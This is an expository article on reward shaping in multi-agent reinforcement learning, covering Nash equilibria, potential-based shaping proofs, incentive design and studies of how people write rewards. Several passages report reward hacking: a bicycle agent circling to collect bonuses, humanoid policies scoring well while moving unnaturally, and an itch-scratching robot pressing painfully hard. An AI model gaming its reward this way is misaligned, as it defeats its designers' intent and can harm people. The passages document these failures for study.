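# Shaping Rewards with Human Goals in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

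## Several learners, one environment, and an added reward

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, usually because the original reward comes too rarely or too late for the program to learn much from it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, share one environment, and the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. Besides speeding up learning, the extra reward can then change which stable pattern of behaviour the group settles into. A person can therefore use it to steer the group towards a preferred pattern, such as two robots lifting a heavy crate together when each would otherwise carry small boxes alone.

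### One learner

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The environment reward is the task's own reward, before any other reward is added.

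A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a delayed reward keeps. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward's weight, which works for episodic tasks that end at a terminal state.

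To choose well, an agent needs to know the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates these values for a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping right from the middle cell has value V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 0.976. Stepping right from the left-hand cell has a value of about 0.857, because the reward is one successful step further away.

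That calculation needs the probabilities, and a learning agent does not have them. Q-learning, a standard method, works from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate at each update. The agent must also explore, commonly with the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. A single agent's estimates converge to the true values if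 it keeps trying every action and α shrinks slowly enough.

This can take a long time because each correction carries value back by only one step. Suppose the table for the corridor starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent walks from left to right without slipping. On the first walk, only the entry for the middle cell changes, from 0 to 0.5. The entry for the left-hand cell stays at zero until the second walk, when it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The delay is small with three cells, but many tasks are longer. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of soccer, where a player receives credit or punishment only after a goal and has to find out which of the many moves before it mattered.

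### Several learners

With more than one agent, the model becomes a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The agents share one state, but each has its own actions and reward function. The probabilities of the next state depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with several agents and a single state is a matrix game, which can be written as a table of payoffs.

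"The best policy" now has no meaning for one agent alone, since what it should do depends on the others. Fix the other agents' policies, and a policy that earns agent i the highest return against them is a best response. A joint policy, which collects the policies of all agents, is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Lu and colleagues write the condition with V for expected return, a star for the equilibrium policies and −i for "all agents except i":

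Vᵢ(s, πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*)

This must hold for every agent i, every alternative policy πᵢ and every state s. Some equilibria require randomized policies. In soccer, for example, an attacker who always goes left is easy to stop. A single agent in a Markov decision process, by contrast, always has a deterministic optimal policy.

An equilibrium can also be a poor one. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) starts from a game in which two agents with two actions each receive a common payoff of x if both take the first action, y if both take the second, and 0 otherwise. If x > y > 0, both matching choices are equilibria, but only the first is optimal. A pair that has settled on the second will stay there, because neither agent gains by switching actions alone. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium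 the learners end up in.

The simplest way to train a group is to give each agent its own Q-table over its own actions and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier call such agents independent learners. This approach is exact as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, but it fails when all the agents are learning. The same action in the same state then leads to different results at different points in training, even though the rules of the game have not changed. The values each agent is estimating shift during training, and the proof that Q-learning finds the optimum no longer applies.

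One remedy is to use joint-action learners, which observe what the other agents do and keep a value for every combination of actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that complex applications mostly use independent learners for this reason, and that self-interested agents may not agree to reveal their actions. The benefit can also be small. In a simple matching game, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners did only somewhat better than independent ones, because an agent that knows the value of every combination must still guess its partner's next action from the partner's past behaviour.

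When the whole group receives a single shared reward, an agent cannot tell from it whether its own action helped. In the matching game with a payoff of 10 for any match and 0 otherwise, both of an agent's actions average 5 while its partner explores at random, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Penalties make this worse, as in another game that Claus and Boutilier describe. Each agent has three actions. Matching on either outer action gives 10, matching on the middle one gives 2, and mismatched outer actions incur a penalty. With a penalty of 100 and a partner acting at random, each outer action averages (10 + 0 − 100) / 3 = −30, while the middle action averages slightly above zero. Both agents therefore learn to avoid the outer actions, and the pair almost always ends up with 2 instead of 10.

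### The added reward

A shaping reward, written F, is an extra reward that a designer adds during training to guide learning. In Q-learning, F is added to the environment reward r, so the bracketed term in the update begins with r + F. The agent trains on this sum, but in the classical arrangement that Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, its performance is still judged on the environment reward alone.

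Reward shaping comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted. Roboticists adopted the method in the early 1990s. Gullapalli and Barto used it to teach a robot to press keys on a keyboard, Dorigo and Colombetti trained a robot to behave somewhat like an animal, and Matarić gave intermediate rewards to a group of mobile robots that learned to forage. These designers chose their bonuses by judgement, without a theorem to show which ones were safe.

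*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes how an added reward can go wrong. A simulated rider had to keep its balance and reach a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent an extra reward whenever it headed for the goal, with no matching penalty when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on one half of each lap and losing nothing on the other.

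*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the arithmetic with a smaller case, in which a bicycle moves along a short row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To make the bicycle hurry, a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now give (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. The agent can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Going back and forth is therefore the better policy under the reward the agent received, and the learning algorithm is working correctly when it finds that policy.

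The repair is to take back on the return journey whatever the outward journey paid. Klassen gives the four states before the goal the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and makes the bonus for each step the change in that number. A step forward still earns 3, a step back now costs 3, and a round trip comes to −2, as it did before anyone added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this construction its general form. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), which expresses how promising that state seems, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

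F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent itself uses. Ng and his co-authors traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses without this form, and they proved that a bonus with it leaves the optimal policies of a single agent as they were.

Multi-agent work was slow to adopt potential-based shaping. Matarić's foraging rewards, for example, were not potential-based, and Devlin and Kudenko warn that such rewards risk encouraging agents to repeat a pointless cycle, as in the bicycle example. Other researchers used potentials with several learners in 2007 and 2008 and reported better equilibria, but nobody had yet published a check that the single-agent guarantee carried over. In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, though it may change which equilibrium the learners reach.

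### A coordination game

To show the difference between the two, Devlin and Kudenko trained agents on a game small enough to solve by hand. The game goes back to *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999), in which Boutilier wanted agents to weigh the prospects of coordinating and decide whether to take on a coordination problem or avoid it. Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 version has two agents, six states and two actions, a and b. Play starts in s1, where only agent 1's action matters.

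| Current state | Agent 1, agent 2 | Next state | Environment reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a, either | s2 | none |
| s1 | b, either | s3 | none |
| s2 | a, a or b, b | s4 | +10 |
| s2 | a, b or b, a | s5 | −10 |
| s3 | either, either | s6 | +9 |

Agent 1 decides at the start whether the pair receives a guaranteed reward of 9 or enters s2, where matching actions give a reward of 10 and mismatched actions give −10. The 2011 experiments used γ = 1, so the return for an episode is the reward at the end of the path.

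If agent 1 opens with a and the agents then both choose a or both choose b in s2, they receive +10, the highest reward in the game. Neither agent can gain by changing its own actions, so both ways of matching are equilibria.

Mismatching is not an equilibrium. Suppose the pair enters s2 and agent 1 chooses a while agent 2 chooses b. Devlin and Kudenko's reason is that agent 1 could have opened with b and received +9 instead of −10. Either agent could also switch its action in s2, and the pair would receive +10.

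On the safe branch, agent 2 cannot affect the reward, so agent 1 only has to compare the safe reward of 9 with what it could get by entering s2. That depends on what agent 2 would do in s2, a state the pair never visits. Let p be the probability that agent 2 would choose a there. Agent 1's expected reward is then 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 from choosing a, and 10 − 20p from choosing b. Neither exceeds 9 as long as p is between 0.05 and 0.95. For example, if agent 2 would choose a or b with equal probability, entering s2 is worth 0, so the safe branch is agent 1's best response. If agent 2 would certainly choose a, agent 1 would do better to enter s2 and choose a as well, for a reward of 10.

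Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria, two in which the agents match and a safe one in which agent 1 stays out of s2. If we ignore choices that affect nothing, this count is exact under Lu and colleagues' stricter condition, which must hold in every state, even those the agents never reach. In s2, the agents are in equilibrium if both choose a, both choose b, or each tosses a coin to decide. s2 is worth 10 in the first two cases, so agent 1 enters, and 0 in the third, so agent 1 stays out.

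The game is hard for independent learners because the best outcome beats the safe one by only one point. Early in training, agent 2 acts more or less at random, so s2 looks far worse than s3. Even after agent 2 has settled on a, an exploration rate of ε = 0.1 makes it act at random one time in ten and pick b in half of those cases. It therefore picks a with probability p = 0.95, and agent 1 can expect a reward of 9 from either branch even if it matches a perfectly. A person who wants the pair to coordinate has to make s2 attractive while the agents are still bad at coordinating.

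## Deciding whether the human goal is the task, a hint, or a choice among outcomes

In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, the environment reward was already highest for the behaviour the person wanted, and the agents only needed help finding it. Often, though, a person wants something that the environment reward leaves out. The designer therefore first has to decide whether the goal is part of the task, a hint about how to do the task, or a preference among several acceptable outcomes. Potential-based shaping suits hints and preferences, but it cannot add a missing goal to the task because it does not change the set of equilibria.

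### A team of delivery robots

Suppose a team of robots carries parcels through an office building, and the environment reward gives the team 1 point for each delivery. The building manager wants the robots to keep the wheelchair ramp clear. This goal is part of the task. The manager would insist on it even if the robots made fewer deliveries as a result, and the environment reward leaves it out.

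The manager also suggests that a robot with a parcel should move towards the delivery address. This suggestion is a hint, because the manager doesn't care about the route itself and would be happy for a robot to drive the other way first to catch a faster lift. The hint helps because a robot that wanders at random rarely delivers anything.

Finally, the manager wants robots that meet in a narrow corridor to keep right. They would pass each other just as quickly if both kept left, and under either rule a robot that switches sides alone causes a jam. Both rules are therefore equilibria with the same environment reward. The manager prefers keeping right only because the robots next door do, so this goal is a choice among outcomes.

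To tell the roles apart, the manager can imagine a team that earns the highest possible environment reward but ignores the wish. If the robots deliver every parcel but block the ramp, the manager will object, so the environment reward is incomplete and the wish is part of the task. If they take unexpected routes, the manager will have no complaint, so the wish is a hint. If they keep left, the manager will accept it with mild regret, so the wish is a choice among outcomes. The wording of a goal doesn't determine its role. "Stay close to the wall" is a hint if its only purpose is to prevent collisions, but it is part of the task if the manager wants the middle of the corridor free for people.

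Designers often write hints into the task reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and judged that 13 rewarded following rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and his co-authors examined eight of the 13 closely and found no description in any of them of which part of the reward was the task and which was the hint.

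Mixing outcomes and hints in one reward does harm because the agent can trade an outcome for a hint. A trade between saving fuel and safety can be worthwhile with the right weights, since people want both, but a car that gives up safety for lane position gains something nobody wanted for its own sake. Knox and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the task reward measure outcomes, put any hint in a separate shaping reward, and report the return with and without that shaping reward.

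### What a hint cannot add

Shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged cannot correct omissions or mistakes in the environment reward. Suppose the manager tries to protect the ramp with a potential of −5 for any state in which a robot is on it and 0 for all other states, without discounting. Driving onto the ramp subtracts 5 points and driving off adds them back, so a robot that uses the ramp as a short cut gets the same return as it would without shaping. A plain penalty of 5 points for each step on the ramp, not added back when the robot leaves, would make the short cut unattractive. It would also change which policies are optimal, which the manager needs in this case.

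A hint cannot fix a wrong reward either. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car whose return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though most people would rather leave the car parked.

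Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a reward matches a person's ranking of behaviours. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs the reward ranks the same way as the person minus the number it ranks the opposite way, all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. The four options in the driving example (safe drive, nine-in-ten gamble, parked car and crash) make six pairs. The reward ranks one pair the opposite way from the person, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

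Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks without a fixed end, potential-based shaping leaves this coefficient unchanged if the behaviours compared have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping shifts all their expected returns by the same amount, so the gamble stays 4 points ahead of the parked car. To reverse that ranking, the designer has to change the reward itself. For example, if a crash returns −100, the gamble's expected return is 9 − 10 = −1, which is lower than the parked car's.

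The corridor rule is different, because keeping right is already an equilibrium. A potential can influence which rule the robots learn while leaving both rules stable. Guiding a single robot may be enough, since the others do best by matching it.

### Changing the game

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between a hint and a new task. Two agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs to agent 1 and agent 2 in the original game and after two changes.

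| Agent 1, agent 2 | Original payoffs | Each agent gets the sum | State potential adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 9 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 9, 4 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |

In the original game, an agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

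If each agent instead receives the sum of both payoffs, cooperating against a cooperator gives 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. Cooperation is now dominant, the better action whatever the other agent does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán uses the same example and calls the result "a different game". He accepts that the change may be good engineering, but insists that the designer report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving it.

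A state potential has no such effect, because the shaping reward F depends only on the states before and after the agents act. This game has one state before the choice and one after it, whatever the agents choose, so F is the same in every cell. With a potential of −4 before the choice, 0 after it and no discounting, F = 0 − (−4) = 4. Defecting still yields 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector.

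Whether the designer should use the sum depends on what the original payoffs represent. If one company owns both agents and cares about their total payoff, the sum was the right environment reward from the start. If the payoffs are the profits of two competing firms, agents trained on the sum will cooperate in the simulation, but neither firm will have a reason to use them.

Giving each agent its own payoff plus half of the other's is a smaller change, but it produces yet another game. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 5 and cooperating gives 4.5, while cooperating against a defector gives 2.5 and defecting gives 1.5. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in both deterministic equilibria one agent cooperates and the other defects. Cooperation becomes dominant only when the weight on the other agent's payoff exceeds two thirds. A designer who changes the payoffs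 therefore has to work out the equilibria of the new game.

### Incentive design

Incentive design is the study of how to choose payoffs so that the resulting equilibrium meets the designer's aim. It involves two nested problems. The designer chooses the payoffs in the outer problem, and the players settle on an equilibrium of the resulting game in the inner one.

Sometimes the designer knows exactly which behaviour should result and wants to change the game as little as possible. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) addresses this problem for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Its method makes the chosen joint policy the only equilibrium by making the policy's actions the unique equilibrium of the payoff table the players face in each state at each step.

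In other cases the payoffs are real payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus for cooperating must exceed 2 points to make cooperation dominant. Paying it to both agents costs more than 4, but cooperation raises their combined payoff by only 4, from 2 to 6.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) includes the cost of incentives in the designer's objective. In its model, a leader offers extra rewards to several followers, each of which then solves its own Markov decision process. In one example, two followers have different goal states, and the leader earns 5 if one follower goes to the other's goal and 6 if both do. The leader must pay 1 to persuade the first follower and 2 to persuade the second. Paying only the first leaves the leader with 5 − 1 = 4, paying only the second leaves 5 − 2 = 3, and paying both leaves 6 − 3 = 3.

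This example also shows why good payments are hard to find. A leader who starts at zero and raises the payments in small steps sees only costs, because neither follower changes course until its payment reaches the threshold. A method that follows local improvements therefore stays at zero and misses the 4 points.

The same problem appeared when Wei and her co-authors ran a larger test with two robots on a 6 × 6 grid. Each robot received 10 for its preferred destination and 8 for either of two others, and the leader wanted both robots to choose the lesser destinations. The leader's final score after costs was 0.07 when the search began from the robots' own best policies, 1.75 from a mixed start, and 8.94 from policies that were already ideal for the leader. The algorithm converged each time, so convergence alone is weak evidence that the payments are good.

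Wei and colleagues also assume that the algorithm has a model of each follower, that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and that no follower's action affects another's state. Robots that can block each other in a corridor violate the last assumption. Their best responses then depend on one another, so the inner problem becomes a game.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) addresses games of this kind. A designer wants to know how a small change in payoffs alters the equilibrium, so that a computer can improve the payoffs step by step. Nash equilibria suit this poorly because they are hard to compute, a game may have several, and some can appear or vanish as the payoffs change.

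Thoma et al. instead use correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by disobeying. They apply this condition with a tolerance of 0.01 and pick the most random distribution that satisfies it. This choice is unique and changes continuously with the payoffs. They also test coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to deviate before seeing the recommendation.

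The method uses two neural networks. The first, the differentiable equilibrium block, learns in advance to predict the chosen equilibrium of any two-player game with two to sixteen actions per player. The second takes a description of a design problem and produces payoffs for it. To train the second network, the program uses the block to predict how players would behave under those payoffs, then scores that behaviour against the designer's aim. It traces the score back through the block, which stays fixed, to find how the payoffs should change.

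The researchers tested the method on three problems. In contract design, an employer sees an outcome but not who worked for it, and offers each of two agents a payment that depends on the outcome. In the inverse problem, the network receives a target pattern of behaviour and must produce a game with that pattern as its equilibrium. In scheduling, two players each send a job to one of several machines, and the network sets taxes so that the busiest machine finishes sooner. The table shows average results for correlated equilibria, first with the equilibrium the block predicted and then with the one an exact solver calculated for the same payoffs.

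| Test | Measure | Predicted equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | change in employer's payoff (higher is better) | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Target behaviour | distance from target (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| Scheduling | change in finishing time (lower is better) | −0.339 | −0.096 |

The method still helped on average under the exact solver. For target behaviour, the result was 0.175, against 0.400 for a game in which the players act uniformly at random. But most of the gain in the other two tests disappeared, and in 48% of the contract problems the employer would have done better to offer nothing. With coarse correlated equilibria, the gain for contracts was more robust, falling from 0.33 to 0.20. Thoma and colleagues suspect the second network learned to exploit errors in the block's predictions, and they suggest training the block further on the games the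 second network produces.

The computation also grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, which limits the number of players, and all three tests used two-player, single-round games. The designer also plans for one particular equilibrium, which a team of learning agents may not reach. Some learning rules are known to approach the set of correlated equilibria, but they are not guaranteed to reach the one the designer assumed.

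### How people write rewards

All these methods assume that the designer has stated the goal correctly, but people often misstate it. The evidence for this comes from tasks with a single agent. There is little reason to expect fewer mistakes with several agents, because the designer must also foresee how they will respond to one another.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward for a simple grid world. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. Participants assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the task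 exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

Even so, 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to express the task in every layout of the grid. Most rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half did when they were in opposite corners. The rewards failed mainly because people rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

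In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of respondents had used trial and error to design their latest reward. This method can also produce a reward that works with the algorithm the designer tested but fails with others. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

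Published rewards have similar faults. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine driving rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way for agents to allow for such mistakes. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously in new ones. The grid-world results support treating the reward this way, since many participants wrote rewards that were right for some layouts and wrong for others.

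Other researchers try to help the person write a better reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives measurable outcomes from a description of the task, removes redundant terms, and uses the person's choices between examples to narrow down the weights.

The alignment coefficient gives people feedback on a reward before they train an agent. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the same hunger task. They picked the reward that led to better performance 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the coefficient was calculated from a ranking based on the task's true score, and a real expert's ranking may be less reliable.

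Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners a harder exercise, tuning eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted later preferences between trained agents only after enough preferences had been recorded. The 10 preferences collected in each round of that project were probably too few.

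Language models can now do much of the trial and error by writing a reward as code, training an agent on it, and revising the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and found that high-scoring policies did not reliably behave as intended. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards scored about as well. In another task, where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The task included being gentle with the patient, but the benchmark's reward did not ensure this.

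## Writing the hint as a difference of potentials, and why the equilibria survive

A potential-based shaping reward, F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), does not change a game's Nash equilibria, even if the potential Φ is poorly chosen. This is because the shaping rewards along a path cancel, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state.

### The cancellation

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted like all its other rewards, add up to

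[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second bracket, multiplied by γ, subtracts it again. In the same way, the second bracket adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After t steps, only two terms are left:

γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks towards zero as t grows. In an episode that ends, the first term is zero if the terminal state has a potential of 0, a rule that needs some care in practice. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

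This holds for failures as well as successes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava, with γ = 0.99. One of the potentials it uses is the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. An agent that reaches the goal and an agent that dies in the lava both collect a discounted shaping total of 1, so their returns differ only in the environment reward.

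The shaping rewards for single steps can still look perverse. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, because the episode ends in a state with potential 0, while the best step forward gives at most 0.12. The agent that dies receives all its remaining shaping reward at once, instead of over the steps it would have taken by walking on.

An agent can also appear to gain from standing still. In a state with Φ = −10 and γ = 0.9, doing nothing gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. If the agent stays forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but every other path from that state has the same total. A plain bonus of 1 per step for standing still would also total 10, but an agent that moved on would stop receiving it.

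### From one path to the whole game

When actions or transitions are random, a policy leads to many possible paths, and its expected return is the average over them. Every path from state s shifts by the same amount, so the average shifts by that amount too. Write V for agent i's expected return without shaping and V′ for its expected return with shaping. For any policies of the agents,

V′ᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s)

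The term that shaping subtracts on the right depends on the state but not on any agent's policy. So when the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i ranks its own policies as it did before shaping, and its best responses are the same. The set of equilibria is therefore unchanged.

Each agent compares only its own returns, so the agents don't need to share a potential. In the team of delivery robots, one robot's potential can be minus the distance to its delivery address, a second robot can have a different address and potential, and a third can learn without shaping. The equilibria are still those of the original game.

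The equation holds for every policy, not only the best ones, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen points out. With several agents, if none could gain more than 0.1 by changing its policy under the original rewards, none can gain more than 0.1 by doing so under the shaped rewards. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) extends this result to any property that depends only on the order of expected returns or the differences between them. Shaping does change absolute returns, so if two robots have different potentials, the one with the higher shaped return may not be the one that earns more under the original rewards.

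Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov used the cancellation argument for a single agent in 2008. Devlin and Kudenko later used it to extend the 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell from one agent to many. They showed that a potential-based reward is sufficient to preserve the equilibria, regardless of how many agents receive one. Lu and colleagues, whose paper was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's appeared, gave each agent a separate potential and proved both sufficiency and a form of necessity.

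Lu and his co-authors also reached sufficiency by another route. They treat each state as a matrix game. Each cell of agent i's table holds Qᵢ(s, a), which is the agent's expected return if the group takes the joint action a now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from every cell makes no action look better or worse compared with the others, so the table keeps its equilibria. It remains to show that the reduced table belongs to the shaped game. Adding and subtracting γΦᵢ(s′) gives

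Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = average over s′ of { r + [γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] + γ[Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′)] }

The first two terms inside the braces are the environment reward and the shaping reward. The third is the discounted value of the next state in the shaped game. The reduced table therefore satisfies the equation that defines the shaped game's table. The proof works state by state, so it covers states that the group never visits, and it also covers equilibria with randomized policies.

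### Two ways to reward coordination

The coordination game from the first section illustrates the cancellation. In it, agent 1 chooses between the safe branch through s3 and the risky state s2, where the agents have to match. To encourage coordination, Devlin and Kudenko gave s1, s2 and s4 (the state after a match) potentials of 5, 10 and 15. All other states had a potential of 0, and γ was 1.

Each episode has three steps, the last of which goes from the scoring state to an end state with potential 0. On the matching path, the pair receives 10 − 5 = 5 for entering s2, 15 − 10 = 5 for reaching s4, and 0 − 15 = −15 for leaving it. These add up to −5, which is minus the potential of s1. The other two paths give the same total.

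| Path | Environment reward | Shaping reward at each step | Return with potentials | Return with plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match: s1, s2, s4, end | 10 | +5, +5, −15 | 5 | 20 |
| mismatch: s1, s2, s5, end | −10 | +5, −10, 0 | −15 | 30 |
| safe: s1, s3, s6, end | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | 4 | 9 |

Matching scores 1 point more than the safe branch and 20 more than mismatching, with or without the potentials. If the designer left out the last step, the matching path would keep a shaping total of +10 while the others stayed at −5, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

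The last column of the table uses a different kind of reward. Devlin and Kudenko also trained agents with plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering s1, s2 and s5 (the state after a mismatch), and these bonuses were not subtracted at later steps. The table omits the s1 bonus because every episode starts there, so it doesn't affect which path earns more. With the other two bonuses, a mismatch earns 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match earns 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe branch still earns 9.

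None of the original equilibria survives. If the agents choose the same action in s2, either can gain 10 points by switching. If agent 1 stays out of s2, it gets 9, but it would get at least 20 by entering. In the new equilibria, agent 1 always enters s2, where the agents either choose different actions or each toss a coin to choose.

The trained agents behaved accordingly. Devlin and Kudenko ran Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each. The agents with plain bonuses settled on mismatching, the outcome with the lowest environment reward. No group with a potential-based reward did so, even when its potential favoured s5. The test was small, with two agents and six states, but the theorem already establishes the general result. The experiment shows that learning agents do adopt the equilibria that a badly chosen bonus creates.

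### What necessity does and does not rule out

A bonus can change the best policy even when it is less obviously bad than 30 points for mismatching. Suppose an agent can go from s1 straight to the final state s3 or make a detour through s2, and a designer gives it 2 points for every step to keep it moving. The direct route has an environment reward of 1, the detour has none, and there is no discounting. With the bonus, the direct route earns 1 + 2 = 3 and the detour earns 2 + 2 = 4, so the detour is now the better route.

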